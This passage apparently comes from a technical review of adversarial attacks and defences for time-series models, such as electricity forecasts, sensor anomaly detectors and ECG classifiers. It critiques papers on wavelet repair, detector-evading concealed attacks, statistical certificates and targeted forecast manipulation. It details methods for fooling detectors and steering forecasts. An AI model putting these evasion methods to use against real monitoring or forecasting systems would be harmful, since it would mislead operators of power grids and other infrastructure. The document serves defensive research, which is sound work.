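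The attack labelled adaptive changes only 40% of the time steps, and the detector caught 99% of those series. But that attack does not try to make the separate forecasts agree. A properly adaptive attacker would add a penalty for disagreement between the forecasts to the objective, and average over the ways the defender might split the series. Slow changes would be a natural choice, because they would shift neighbouring odd and even readings by almost the same amount.

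The detector leaves the operator without a usable input. *Detect, Repair and Audit*, a November 2026 paper involving several of the same researchers, adds a repair step. Its system uses six specialist models and a coordinator, trained together by reinforcement learning, to determine whether to reject a window of 256 hourly readings. The best version had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) above 0.91 in every test.

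The repair uses a wavelet transform instead of an autoencoder. Wavelets are short waves, each confined to one stretch of the window, so they can represent a sudden jump with a few large coefficients. The system repairs a rejected window as follows:

1. Split the window into one slow band and four bands of faster detail.
2. Find the most similar clean window in the same customer's history. If none is close enough, skip the repair and use a simple forecast that assumes recent demand will persist.
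3. Shrink every detail coefficient towards zero by a threshold τ, and set it to zero if it is smaller than τ. With τ = 0.2, a coefficient of 0.15 becomes 0 and one of 1.0 becomes 0.8. Choose the threshold for each band so that the result comes as close as possible to the historical window.
4. Rebuild the window and pass it to the forecaster.

The customer's own history therefore replaces a learned manifold. The researchers used two attacks, one that queries the forecaster and one that generates realistic anomalies. They report the relative squared error, which is the squared distance from the clean series divided by the clean series' squared distance from its own average.

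| Data and attack | Input error | TimeLLM forecast error | TimesFM forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US regions, query attack | 2.42 → 1.58 | 0.83 → 0.42 | 0.66 → 0.59 |
| US regions, generated anomalies | 11.54 → 1.92 | 10.42 → 1.14 | 1.28 → 1.00 |
| Romania, query attack | 2.52 → 1.64 | 1.19 → 0.72 | 0.52 → 0.47 |
| Romania, generated anomalies | 9.52 → 1.77 | 5.42 → 0.63 | 1.11 → 0.96 |

*Error before → after repair. Forecast errors compare each forecast with the one the same model makes from clean input.*

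Repair reduced the error everywhere, including on a third dataset of individual customers. But all four repaired inputs still have an error above 1, which is the error of a flat line at the clean window's average. A few nearly constant windows, for which the divisor is tiny, may inflate the averages, and they are probably why the input error on the third dataset is still about 204,000 after repair. TimesFM's forecasts improved by only 9% to 22% in the table's four settings.

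The system depends on past data that resemble the present. With 10,000 past windows from the same customer and season, repair cut the input error by 61.8%, compared with 31.6% for a standard smoothing filter. During rare events, repair cut the error by 29.4%. The system left 45% of the windows it had rejected unrepaired, and repair made the forecast worse for 9.7% of the rest, compared with 2.1% under normal conditions. An unusual surge in demand, like an attack, lies off the surface that past data describe, so a repair step cannot reliably distinguish the two.

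The threat model in *Detect, Repair and Audit* assumes the attacker knows how the defence works but not its calibrated settings. Neither of the two attacks uses that knowledge, so the adaptive case is untested. An informed attacker could target the slow band, which contains fluctuations longer than about 32 hours, because the repair does not apply a threshold to it. The threat model itself lists gradual shifts as a way to evade detection.

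### Missing and noisy gradients

Even a white-box attack can make a repair step look stronger than it is. If P is the repair, the attacker needs

∇ₓL = J_Pᵀ · ∇L(P(x), y)

where J_P is the matrix of derivatives of the repaired window with respect to the input, and the gradient on the right is taken at the repaired window. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner identified three ways in which such a gradient can mislead in their 2018 study of image defences, and all three can occur in purification.

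A defense may have no useful gradient. In the electricity system, a small change to the input usually doesn't affect which historical window is chosen, but a slightly larger one can switch it. The derivative of that choice is therefore zero almost everywhere, as it is with rounded readings.

Diffusion purification draws new random noise each time it runs, so a gradient computed for one draw may point the wrong way for the next.

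The gradient through 44 denoising steps can also vanish or explode, because it is a product of 44 factors. About 1% of the gradient is left if each factor shrinks it by 10%, and it grows 66-fold if each enlarges it by 10%.

None of this moves the nearest adversarial example further away, so an evaluation has to work around it. For a missing gradient, the method Athalye and colleagues use against rounding carries over, with J_P treated as the identity matrix. This works because a good repair barely changes clean inputs, so its output moves roughly as its input does. The attack step becomes

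x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L(P(x′), y)) )

For random repairs, the attacker averages the gradient over K draws of the noise:

g = (1/K) · Σ ∇ₓL(P(x′, nᵢ), y)

Averaging 100 draws of the gradient reduces its random part tenfold, for example from five times the size of the useful part to half its size. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) uses both techniques to test its own image defence. If gradients vanish or explode, the attacker can rewrite the computation or use a loss that acts on the intermediate steps.

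Such tests require a lot of computation. An attack with 100 steps and 20 draws per step, against a repair with 44 denoising steps, needs 88,000 forward and 88,000 backward passes through the diffusion network for one example. This is practical for a small network that processes sensor features, but for large image models the amount of computation delayed reliable answers by years.

Stronger attacks have repeatedly exposed weaknesses in image purification defences. MagNet, a defence from 2017, used autoencoders both to flag inputs far from the manifold and to move the others closer to it. Carlini and Wagner broke it within the year. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) tested its defence with full gradients through the diffusion process and still reported much higher robustness than earlier defences. *DiffAttack* (2023) successfully attacked such defences, and attributed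 the failure of existing automatic attacks to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) says that a comprehensive evaluation found the gains from diffusion models to be overestimated.

Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet against a strong standard set of attacks that may change each pixel by up to 4/255. This was about two points above the previous best, but the classifier still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. They also explain that adding noise helps only up to a certain level, beyond which the diffusion model may rebuild a realistic image of the wrong class.

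Their method takes 1.08 seconds per image, compared with 47 for the best earlier one. The wavelet defence for electricity forecasts takes an average of 8 milliseconds to detect an attack and repair the input, in a setting where control messages have to arrive within 16. The speeds aren't directly comparable, because images are much larger than the 256 readings the wavelet defence handles, but a diffusion model would need to run very few steps to meet the 16-millisecond limit.

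Another option is to use the autoencoder during adversarial training, as Li, Yin and colleagues do for images in *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection* (2025). They report that pulling adversarial examples towards the manifold helps the classifier learn their correct labels, and that their method improves robustness over earlier adversarial training. The classifier also learns to handle any perturbation that the projection doesn't remove.

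### When distance from the manifold is the alarm

Autoencoders can also detect anomalies in sensor data. An engineer trains one on normal operation and raises an alarm when the reconstruction error

r(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖₂

exceeds a threshold. If the autoencoder were an exact projection, r would be the distance from the manifold of normal data, and an attack of length ε could change it by at most ε.

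An attacker therefore needs a much smaller change to cause a false alarm than to hide a serious fault. Suppose the alarm threshold is 1. A normal window with an error of 0.8 needs a change of only 0.2, directly away from the manifold, to set off the alarm. A serious fault with an error of 5 needs a change of at least 4 to go unnoticed. A trained autoencoder offers no such guarantee, because its encoder may respond strongly to small off-manifold changes.

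Tariq, Le and Woo (2022), in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, attacked three detectors with changes of up to 0.1 standard deviations per reading. One of them, MSCRED, is an encoder-decoder that relies on reconstruction error. On synthetic data with 30 channels, its F1 score fell from 0.890 to 0.493 under a one-step attack and 0.492 under projected gradient descent. They report that the reconstruction error stayed above the threshold throughout, so MSCRED classified everything as an anomaly.

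The published scores don't match the description of MSCRED flagging everything under attack. That would give a recall (the share of anomalies caught) of 1, but the table gives 0.5. A recall of 0.5 with a precision of 0.487 is what averaging over both classes would give if MSCRED had flagged nothing. The attack clearly made MSCRED useless, but the text and table are inconsistent about whether it flagged everything or nothing.

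The results for MTAD-GAT, a detector that combines reconstruction with forecasting, are more consistent. Projected gradient descent lowered its F1 score from 0.950 to 0.687 on Mars rover data, from 0.894 to 0.775 on satellite data, and from 0.999 to 0.665 on computer server data. Tariq and colleagues attribute the fall on the rover data to many false alarms. Attacks computed on a simpler substitute network, without access to the detector, still lowered the rover score to 0.727.

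The third detector monitored a Korean Earth-observation satellite and raised alarms based on forecast errors. Both attacks made it flag every input. After Tariq and colleagues reported the problem, its developers reproduced the attacks on the deployed system and took it offline.

These attacks raise the model's error, so they should produce false alarms. To hide a real fault, an attack must instead lower the error on an anomalous window until it passes as normal. Tariq and colleagues name this as one of the attacker's goals, but they don't report how large a change it takes. Measuring that change would directly test the geometric account, which predicts that it grows with the fault's distance from normal data.

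## Attacks that keep a series close to real data

Intrinsic features alone cannot be a full defence if an attacker can cause errors without leaving the data manifold. Several research groups have built attacks designed to keep a series realistic. Nobody can compute the distance to the true manifold, so each attack uses a substitute, such as similarity in summary statistics, similarity in shape after stretching, or the output of a trained detector. The conclusions we can draw about intrinsic features from these attacks depend on how good the substitute is.

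### Matching summary statistics

Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, measure closeness by summary statistics. Their attack, TSA-STAT, computes the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square and either the skewness (lopsidedness) or the kurtosis (weight of extreme values) of each channel. It requires

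|Sᵢ(x′) − Sᵢ(x)| ≤ εᵢ

for every statistic Sᵢ in every channel. To build x′, the attack multiplies powers of each reading by coefficients that it optimises:

x′ₜ = a₀ₜ + a₁ₜ·xₜ + a₂ₜ·xₜ²

The loss adds a Carlini-Wagner term for a chosen wrong label to the differences in the statistics. For a single series, simple addition can reach every adversarial example that such polynomials can, because any x′ equals x + δ with δ = x′ − x, although Belkhouja and Doppa say otherwise. The polynomial helps when an attacker reuses the same coefficients on many series, since the change then adapts to each one. Belkhouja and Doppa used reusable attacks of this kind when they compared polynomial degrees and found that degrees 1 and 2 beat plain addition.

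They attacked convolutional networks on nine datasets. On WISDM and HAPT, two sets of activity data from phone sensors, the attack produced the chosen wrong label at least 70% of the time in most settings, including against networks trained on standard attacks. It did worse on the Chlorine Concentration data, where it performed about as well as the fast gradient sign method. Attacks computed on one convolutional network also fooled recurrent networks that the attacker had never queried. Success rates ranged from 37% to 89% on eight datasets but were below 6% on the ninth.

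This definition is weak because none of its statistics depends on the order of the readings. The series (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2) and its reordering (0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4) have the same mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis, so an attacker could swap one for the other and meet every limit exactly. The root mean square adds no information, since the mean and standard deviation determine it. Autocorrelation, which compares each reading with earlier ones, does depend on order, but Belkhouja and Doppa considered it and left it out of the final set.

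In practice, the attack seems to keep series closer to real data than its definition requires. On two-dimensional maps of WISDM and HAPT, the attacked series were mostly at least as close to their originals as those produced by projected gradient descent. But a success rate under these limits doesn't measure how often attacks succeed when the series stay on the manifold.

### What the certificate guarantees

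A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within some limit can alter a model's output. Belkhouja and Doppa say their certificate covers every series whose channel means lie within δ of the original's. This cannot be right as stated, because if an engineer rescales all windows to a mean of zero, every window meets the condition for every other, and the classifier would have to give them all the same label.

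The proof supports a narrower claim about votes. Take a window of d readings from one channel, add independent Gaussian noise of variance v to every reading, and repeat this many times. Let p₁ be the share of noisy copies that receive the most common label and p₂ the share that receive the runner-up. Now shift the whole window by a constant c and add the same kind of noise. A standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, the Rényi divergence of order α, is

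D = α·d·c² / (2v)

Running both sets of copies through a classifier cannot increase this divergence. For the most common label to change, however, the divergence must reach at least

L = −log( 1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2·[ ½(p₁^(1−α) + p₂^(1−α)) ]^(1/(1−α)) )

The majority label therefore stays the same as long as

c² < 2v·L / (α·d)

for some α. Suppose the window has 100 readings, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the vote splits 90% to 10%. The best choice of α is about 1.5, where L/α is 0.53, and the largest safe shift is about 0.010.

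The same calculation works for any fixed change δ, with ‖δ‖₂² in place of d·c². In the example, the majority label stays the same under every change with an ℓ2 length below about 0.10. This is an ordinary guarantee about the raw signal, and matching the mean does not extend it. Raising half of the readings by 0.1 and lowering the other half by 0.1 leaves the mean unchanged, but this change has a length of 1, so the certificate does not cover it.

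Three further gaps remain:

- The guarantee applies to the majority vote over noisy copies. The network's answer to the single clean series can still change.
- The algorithm estimates the vote from a few thousand random draws and treats the estimates as exact.
- A constant shift leaves the standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis unchanged, so the proof cannot say how large a change in those statistics is safe, although Belkhouja and Doppa derive bounds for them.

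The published formula also wrongly uses the covariance of the noise where the divergence requires its inverse. For independent noise, this makes the certified radius too large by a factor of 1/v, so the radius in the example would be 1.03 instead of 0.010. A shift of 1.03 is ten times the noise's standard deviation at every reading. The noisy copies of the shifted window would hardly overlap with those of the original, so the vote on one set could not be used to predict the vote on the other.

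If the experiments used the formula as printed, the resulting radii are unreliable, including the reported bound of at least 1 for about 28% of the WISDM data. Belkhouja and Doppa also found that certified accuracy fell faster with more noise and took this as a sign of unstable inputs, but the misplaced covariance alone would produce the same pattern.

### Closeness after stretching time

In *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, the same group (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) built a companion attack that instead measures distance with dynamic time warping, which lets one reading match several successive readings in the other series.

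Euclidean distance compares two series reading by reading, so it can place a pulse closer to a flat line than to the same pulse one step later. For example, the pulses x = (0, 1, 0, 0) and z = (0, 0, 1, 0) differ by 1 at two readings, so the distance between them is √2, or about 1.41. The distance from either pulse to a flat line of zeros is only 1.

Warping fills in a table of costs from the top left:

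C(i, j) = (xᵢ − zⱼ)² + min{ C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1) }

| Early pulse ↓ / late pulse → | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **0** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The bottom right entry is the warping distance, here 0. The path with the smallest total distance matches the first reading of the early pulse to the first two readings of the late one, then the two peaks to each other, then the remaining zeros.

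For pulses that differ only in timing, warping distance follows the data manifold much better than Euclidean distance does, because moving along the manifold leaves the warping distance at 0. But the warping distance between (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) is also 0, although the second pulse lasts twice as long. If a label depends on the duration of an event or the spacing between heartbeats, an attacker can change the correct label with almost no change in warping distance.

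Computing the best alignment at every step of an attack would be slow, so Belkhouja and colleagues choose a random alignment in advance and penalise the distance along it. The warping distance is the minimum over all alignments, so the distance along any one of them is an upper bound on it. They had to exclude alignments far from the diagonal of the table after one produced a series that no longer looked like the original. Another term in the loss rewards Euclidean distance from the original, which steers the attack towards examples that standard attacks would miss.

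On five datasets, including heart recordings and racket-sport movements, the white-box attack made the classifier give every chosen wrong label for every input. The attack penalises warping distance but does not cap it, so the perfect success rate does not measure how close the attacked series stayed to the originals.

Belkhouja and colleagues also prove that, for the same numerical limit, the set of series an attacker can reach under warping strictly contains the set reachable under Euclidean distance. This follows because the permitted alignments include matching the readings one to one. The theorem does not show that the additional series are realistic.

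### Starting from the network's own mistakes

Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *TSFool*, argue from the manifold hypothesis. In their account, a network separates classes along a manifold of features it has learned, while people compare the visible shapes of series. Where the two disagree, a series can sit in the middle of its own class to a human eye and still land in another class for the network. TSFool looks for such series among real data and uses them as guides:

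1. Build a simplified copy of the recurrent network. The copy is an automaton, a table of states and the probabilities of moving between them, and it groups readings into narrow intervals of their raw values.
2. Run the network and the automaton on labelled series. Keep each series that the automaton labels correctly and the network does not.
3. For each of these, find the nearest series of the same class that the network labels correctly.
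4. Move from the correctly labelled series along a straight line towards the misclassified one, and stop just before the network's label changes.
5. Add a little noise in the same direction, at randomly chosen time steps, to cross the boundary.

If PCA leaves both real series unchanged, it also leaves every series on the line between them unchanged, and it can remove only part of the final noise. An autoencoder might do better, because a straight line between two points on a curved manifold can leave the manifold. For example, averaging two series that each have one pulse, at different times, gives a series with two pulses of half the height, which may not resemble any real recording. But the attacker could also submit the misclassified series itself, which is real data.

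On ten UCR datasets, TSFool had an average success rate of 87.76%, compared with 83.53% for the best of nine other attacks. These rates are not directly comparable, because the other attacks' rates appear to count every test series that the network mislabels after the attack. With two classes, an attack that flips every predicted label also corrects the network's original mistakes, so its success rate equals the network's accuracy before the attack. On the heartbeat dataset ECG200, where the network was 74% accurate, three of the other attacks scored exactly 74%. TSFool starts only from series that the network labelled correctly, so its rate can reach 100%. When Wang and colleagues gave the other attacks the same starting series, the best of them reached 84.29%.

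TSFool's results also come from few independent cases. The attack makes a batch of noisy variants from each pair of series, and the published counts are all multiples of 20. If each batch held 20 variants, the 100% success rate on the GunPoint dataset came from four pairs.

### Is TSFool harder to notice?

Wang and colleagues propose a "camouflage coefficient" to measure how well an attacked series hides in its original class i after the network assigns it to class j:

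C = ( ‖x′ − mᵢ‖ / dᵢ ) / ( ‖x′ − mⱼ‖ / dⱼ )

Here m is the average series of a class and d is the average distance of its members from m. A value below 1 means the attacked series is relatively closer to its original class. TSFool averaged 0.81, and competing attacks averaged 0.88 to 1.20. With the same starting series, the competing Boundary Attack reached 0.62 but succeeded only 39% of the time.

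A low coefficient is weak evidence that a series is realistic. The class average has a coefficient of 0, the best possible value, but averaging many pulses that occur at different times produces a low, wide hump that no sensor recorded.

The size of TSFool's perturbations depends heavily on which series it attacks. They averaged 4.63% of the data's range, smaller than those of all but two rival attacks. An extended version, which has to attack every test series, needed 10.71%, about twice the Carlini-Wagner attack's 5.16% on the same task. The extended version did succeed more often than Carlini-Wagner.

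Wang and colleagues also asked 65 volunteers to judge plots of heartbeats. When they compared a TSFool series with one from projected gradient descent, 87% of the votes went to the TSFool series as the better fit to the original class. This was an easy comparison for TSFool, because projected gradient descent made changes about twice as large on this dataset. The Carlini-Wagner attack would have been a harder test, since its changes were the same average size as TSFool's.

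Four general anomaly detectors give a broader comparison. These are their F1 scores for finding the attacks:

| Attack | One-class SVM | Isolation forest | Local outlier factor | LSTM detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| HopSkipJump (query attack) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| TSFool | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

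TSFool is the hardest attack to find for three of the four detectors, but its lead over Carlini-Wagner is only about two hundredths. These detectors look for unusual data in general, and one trained on attacked series is harder to evade.

### Training an attack against a detector

Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, make a trained detector part of the attack. The detector, or discriminator, outputs the probability D(x) that somebody has tampered with a series. Each attack step raises the classifier's loss and lowers that probability:

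x ← x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ[ L(f(x), y) − λ·log D(x) ] )

The weight λ sets how much the attacker prioritizes staying hidden. To make the detector sensitive, Sokerin and colleagues train it on strong attacks, then repeatedly cut the attack strength by a fifth and retrain it until the detector's accuracy drops to 90%.

They ran the attack on six UCR datasets and four kinds of network. The "harmonic" version replaces the weighted sum with a harmonic mean of the two goals, so it has no λ to tune. Subtracting their published averages from 1 gives these F1 scores:

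| Attack | Classifier's F1 under attack | Detector's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated sign attack | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| Smooth attack | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Concealed attack, harmonic | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Concealed attack, weighted sum | 0.26 | 0.12 |

The weighted-sum attack loses some of its effect on the classifier, but the detector barely picks it up. The smooth attack, which penalises jumps between neighbouring readings, is less effective against the classifier and easier to detect than either concealed version.

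Random guessing on balanced data would give a detector an F1 score of 0.5, so a score of 0.12 means that the attack made the detector perform worse than chance. The detector's parameters were fixed, it had trained only on plain attacks, and the attacker could follow its gradient. The experiment is therefore a good adaptive test of the detector as a defence, and the detector fails it. The result is much weaker evidence that the attacked series are realistic, because a second detector with a different architecture, or with concealed attacks in its training data, might still find them. The comparison with the smooth attack also favours the concealed versions, because the smooth attack had no access to the detector's gradient.

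The method did poorly with SimBA, an attack that tries random changes and keeps those that work. The detector had trouble learning to recognize these changes, so it could not guide the attack away from them.

In August 2026, a group that includes two of the same researchers published *GENADA*, a faster kind of attack (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026). It trains a generator network to output the perturbation directly, so the attacker needs no gradients after training. In tests on three two-class datasets with three classifiers each, the best GENADA version changed the predicted label of 66% to 97% of series, but the iterated sign attack did better in six of the nine cases. GENADA's largest win, 67% against 11%, came on a recurrent network where a single gradient step had reached 36%. The iterated attack takes ten steps, so its lower score suggests that it was working badly there.

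GENADA's only constraint on realism is the size of the change. During training, a smooth function keeps each reading's change within ε, but in use the single-step attack moves every reading by exactly +ε or −ε, with ε between 0.3 and 0.4 on normalised data. Baronov and colleagues observe visible artefacts in some of the results and leave a discriminator-based version to future work. Sokerin and colleagues' detectors caught most plain sign attacks, so a trained detector would probably catch many of GENADA's single-step attacks too. A generator trained against such a detector could produce attacks that are both fast and hard to detect.

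### Changing the code instead of the series

An attacker who has an autoencoder can stay on its learned surface by changing a series' code z instead of the series itself. The decoder, written G here because D now stands for the detector, turns the changed code back into a series:

maximise L( f(G(z + η)), y )  subject to  ‖η‖₂ ≤ r

In the earlier pure-tone example, where the code is an angle, every attacked pair of readings stays on the circle, so the repair step leaves it unchanged.

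The limit r does not correspond to a fixed change in sensor units. A change of 0.1 radians moves the pair of readings by about 0.1 if the tone has height 1, and by about 5 if it has height 50. Success rates at a given r are therefore not comparable with those at a given ε. The learned surface is only an estimate. If real data fall into separate clusters, a decoder usually fills the gap between them with series that nobody has recorded, and a code attack may produce one of these.

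Codes are especially useful for event sequences, because an attacker cannot add 0.1 to an event. A bank's record of a loan application might read "received, income checked, payslip requested, income checked, approved". Swapping two events at random can put "approved" before "received", which the bank's rules make impossible. *Generating Realistic Adversarial Examples for Business Processes using Variational Autoencoders* (Stevens, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2024) attacks models of such processes by changing the code. A variational autoencoder learns codes so that nearby ones decode to similar, plausible sequences, so the attacker does not have to write down the rules.

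Even when an altered series is realistic, a changed prediction may not be an error. In the loan record, for example, a small change to the code might add a second request for a payslip and switch the model's prediction to a rejection. No bank handled that altered application, so nobody knows whether the prediction is wrong.

### When the correct label changes too

An attacked series can have a different correct label from the original, which gives four possibilities:

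| | Correct label stays the same | Correct label changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's label changes** | The model makes a true error | The model may be right |
| **Model's label stays the same** | The model is right | The model misses a real change |

Attack success rates normally include every case in the top row, but only those in the top left cell are true errors. Intrinsic features cannot fix such an error if the series lies on the manifold.

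Whether a label has changed depends on what the label describes. In the vibration sensor example, if a bump higher than 0.15 indicates a worn bearing, an attacker can hide the wear by lowering the recorded bump from 0.2 to 0.1. "No fault" is then correct as a description of the recording, but the bearing is still worn and the operator will not find out. No model that reads only this sensor can detect the wear, because the recording is identical to one from a healthy machine. The defender needs a second source of information, such as another sensor that the attacker cannot reach.

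To see whether standard attacks might change the correct label, Belkhouja and colleagues compared attack budgets with the distances between classes. In WISDM, some windows of different activities are at most 2 apart in ℓ2 distance, while standard attacks needed a budget of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of windows. If two clean windows with different labels are less than twice the attack budget ε apart, some point lies within ε of both, so no classifier can label both neighbourhoods correctly and some of the measured vulnerability is unavoidable.

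But the closest pair of windows may be far from typical, and an attack does not necessarily move towards the other class. A jagged change and a real change of activity can both have length 2 and point in completely different directions. The distances show that label changes are possible at these budgets, but not that they happened.

Belkhouja and Doppa's second argument is that training on standard attacks lowered their networks' clean accuracy, while training on TSA-STAT series did not. On the Synthetic Control data, training on TSA-STAT series raised accuracy from 90% to 97%. They conclude that the networks had learned wrong labels from the standard attacks. But adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy somewhat even when the labels are right, so the drop could have another cause.

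More direct evidence comes from the TSFool study, whose volunteers also judged whether each of seven attacked heartbeats fitted its original class or the class the network had assigned. Most chose the original class for five of the heartbeats, but the network's class for the other two. Those two may be ambiguous rather than misclassified, although a cardiologist's opinion would be stronger evidence.

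Simulated data would allow a cleaner test. In the Cylinder-Bell-Funnel dataset, every series is a plateau, a rising ramp or a falling ramp with random timing and added noise, and the formula for each class is public. An experimenter can therefore calculate which class most likely produced an attacked series, without relying on a trained classifier that the attack might also fool. A misclassification would count as a true error only if the original class were still the most likely one. The experimenter could then repeat the attacks with a projection in front of the network, letting the attacker take it into account, to measure how many true errors intrinsic features fail to prevent.

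## Forecasting and financial prices

Altering a window of sensor data can change its correct label, but falsifying a forecasting model's inputs does not change the outcome being forecast. For example, falsifying last week's electricity readings does not change tomorrow's demand. Financial markets are a partial exception, because an attacker who places real orders can move the price being forecast.

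### What counts as success

Every forecast is off by some amount, so an attacker needs a numerical goal. The simplest is to raise the mean squared or mean absolute error above its level on clean input. A dishonest trader would often gain more from a forecast wrong in a chosen direction, and the two goals can require very different changes to the input.

Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, compared them on shares in the S&P 500. The target was N-HiTS, a neural network that reads 100 days of prices and predicts the next 20. The attacker could move each daily price by up to 2% of the share's median price. One attack, which targets the slope m between the first and last forecast days, minimises

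c · e^(−t·d·m)

where t is 1 for an upward push and −1 for a downward one, and c and d are positive constants.

| Attack | Mean absolute error ($) | Slope of the forecast ($ per day) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 0.034 |
| Basic iterative method, maximising error | 3.38 | 0.035 |
| Slope attack, upwards | 2.26 | 0.068 |
| Slope attack, downwards | 2.23 | −0.0002 |

An attack designed to maximise forecast error raised the error by 57% but barely changed the forecast's slope. The upward slope attack doubled the slope and raised the error by only 5%, so an alarm based on forecast error would probably miss it. A network trained to detect the slope attack was right 52% of the time, and 56% of the time for a version of the attack that fits the slope to all forecast days. These percentages are consistent with a test on 72 clean and 72 attacked series, which is too few to distinguish either result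 from guessing.

An attacker can also specify the whole forecast. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fre-CW*, adapted the Carlini-Wagner attack to push a forecast f(x + r) towards a target series y′, by minimising

(1 − α)·[ ‖r‖₂ + MSE(f(x + r), y′) ] + α·[ |F(x + r) − F(x)| + |F(f(x + r)) − F(y′)| ]

Here MSE is the mean squared error and F splits a series into waves of different frequencies. The terms weighted by α keep the input's waves close to the original's and match the forecast's waves to the target's. On 15-minute data from an electricity transformer, the average distance between a Transformer model's forecast and the target was 0.358 without an attack. Projected gradient descent reduced it to 0.262 and the adapted Carlini-Wagner attack to 0.210. Adding the frequency terms to the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced it to 0.198. Most of the improvement over projected gradient descent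 therefore came from the Carlini-Wagner optimisation.

However, these attacks may not have made the forecasts worse. The target was the true future with 10% of each value's size added. If the data have a standard deviation of about one, that target is on average no more than about 0.1 from the truth. A forecast 0.198 from the target is then at most about 0.3 from the truth, and could be more accurate than the clean forecast. The attacker also needs to know the true future to build the target. The experiment shows that an attacker can steer these forecasters, but a target at a fixed distance from the clean forecast would test harm better.

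Some forecasters return a probability distribution, and the user acts on a statistic of it, such as the expected price in ten days or the expected payoff of an option. Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, attack that statistic directly. Their forecaster predicts a distribution for the next value, draws a sample from it, feeds the sample back in and repeats. No formula gives the expected statistic, so the attacker averages over many sampled futures and needs a gradient through the sampling. The solution is to write each sampled value as

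yᵢ = μᵢ + ηᵢ·σᵢ

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the predicted mean and standard deviation and ηᵢ is random noise. Once the attacker has drawn the noise, yᵢ depends smoothly on the input, and ordinary gradients work. In tests on stock trading and electricity demand, this method beat an alternative that weights whole sampled futures by how their probability changes.

### One false value per time step

Sliding a 96-step window over 1,000 readings gives 905 windows. An attacker who changes each window separately chooses 905 × 96 = 86,880 numbers, but a stored record can hold only 1,000 of them.

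In the attacks that Su and colleagues built to respect this limit, the one change at each time step can be up to 10% of the reading. To choose its direction, they add up the gradients from every window that contains the reading:

gₜ = Σᵢ ∂Lᵢ/∂vₜ

where vₜ is the reading at time t and Lᵢ is the forecast loss for window i. Suppose a reading appears in three windows with gradients of 3, −1 and −1. Separate attacks would raise the reading in one window and lower it in the other two. The sum is 1, so the consistent attack raises it in all three, accepting a small loss in two windows for a larger gain in the third.

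The table shows how much the attacks raised the mean squared error, averaged over four forecasting models. Su and colleagues made the rival attacks consistent by picking one window's change at random for each time step.

| Data | Best rival, made consistent | Pooled gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformer | 6.4% | 10.9% |
| Electricity consumption | 8.4% | 25.7% |
| Road traffic | 3.1% | 9.5% |

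Random picking is a crude way to repair the damage from an attack, so these rival methods are weak. One model's 56% increase also accounts for much of the electricity average.

Attacks do much less damage when they must use the same false value for a data point in every window that contains it. On the traffic data, the pooled attack raised the error of TimesNet, a convolutional forecaster, by 15%. When Su and colleagues let the eight rival attacks use a different false value in each window, seven of them raised the error by 60% to 105%. Evaluations that ignore the overlap between windows can therefore greatly overstate the damage someone could do by editing a stored record.

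Even 15% is probably too high for a live system. The sum for time t includes windows that start at t, and their targets run 191 steps into the future. With hourly data, the attacker would have to know almost eight days of readings in advance.

Storing a single record works like a projection if the forecaster reads from that record, because it confines the attacker to 1,000 of the 86,880 directions without requiring an estimate of intrinsic dimension. An attacker who intercepts each request to a forecasting service can send different values every time, unless the service compares successive requests. Keeping the changes consistent may also make low-pass filters less useful, because Su and colleagues' plots show smoother changes from the pooled attack than from competing attacks.

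### Choosing when to attack

*INTARG* describes an attacker who sees data only as they arrive and alters fewer than 10% of the time steps. The forecasting model predicts household electricity use one minute ahead, with an interval meant to contain the true value a set percentage of the time. The attack starts whenever that interval is among the widest tenth of recent ones. On data from 25 Texas homes, the forecast error reached 2.42 times the error under an attack that altered about as many steps but did not use the intervals.

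This ratio is a poor measure of the damage, because the error covers only the attacked steps and there is no clean error for the same steps. *INTARG* treats a wide interval as a sign of confidence, although wide intervals normally indicate uncertainty. The attack therefore picks moments, often demand peaks, when the forecast would probably have been poor anyway. The effect of the budget supports this reading. With an iterated attack on the Texas data, tripling ε from 0.05 to 0.15 raised the error only from 0.241 to 0.289. Extending that trend back to ε = 0 gives an error above 0.2 with no attack.

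The same experiments include a detector based on the local intrinsic dimensionality of the forecaster's internal representation. Its F1 score stayed below 0.6 for both attacks and below 0.27 for the selective one. It scored this low even though the attacker did not try to evade it, so the results only weakly support using local intrinsic dimensionality to detect attacks on electricity data.

### State space forecasters

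A state space model summarises past readings in a short list of numbers, called the state, which it updates with each new reading. Its forecasts depend only on the state, so the model already discards most directions in a long window. How easily an attacker can change the forecast depends on how the model computes the state.

Suppose clean windows are straight lines, so that two numbers, a level and a slope, describe each one. One forecaster takes both from the last two readings. Twelve steps ahead, it predicts

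13xₜ − 12xₜ₋₁

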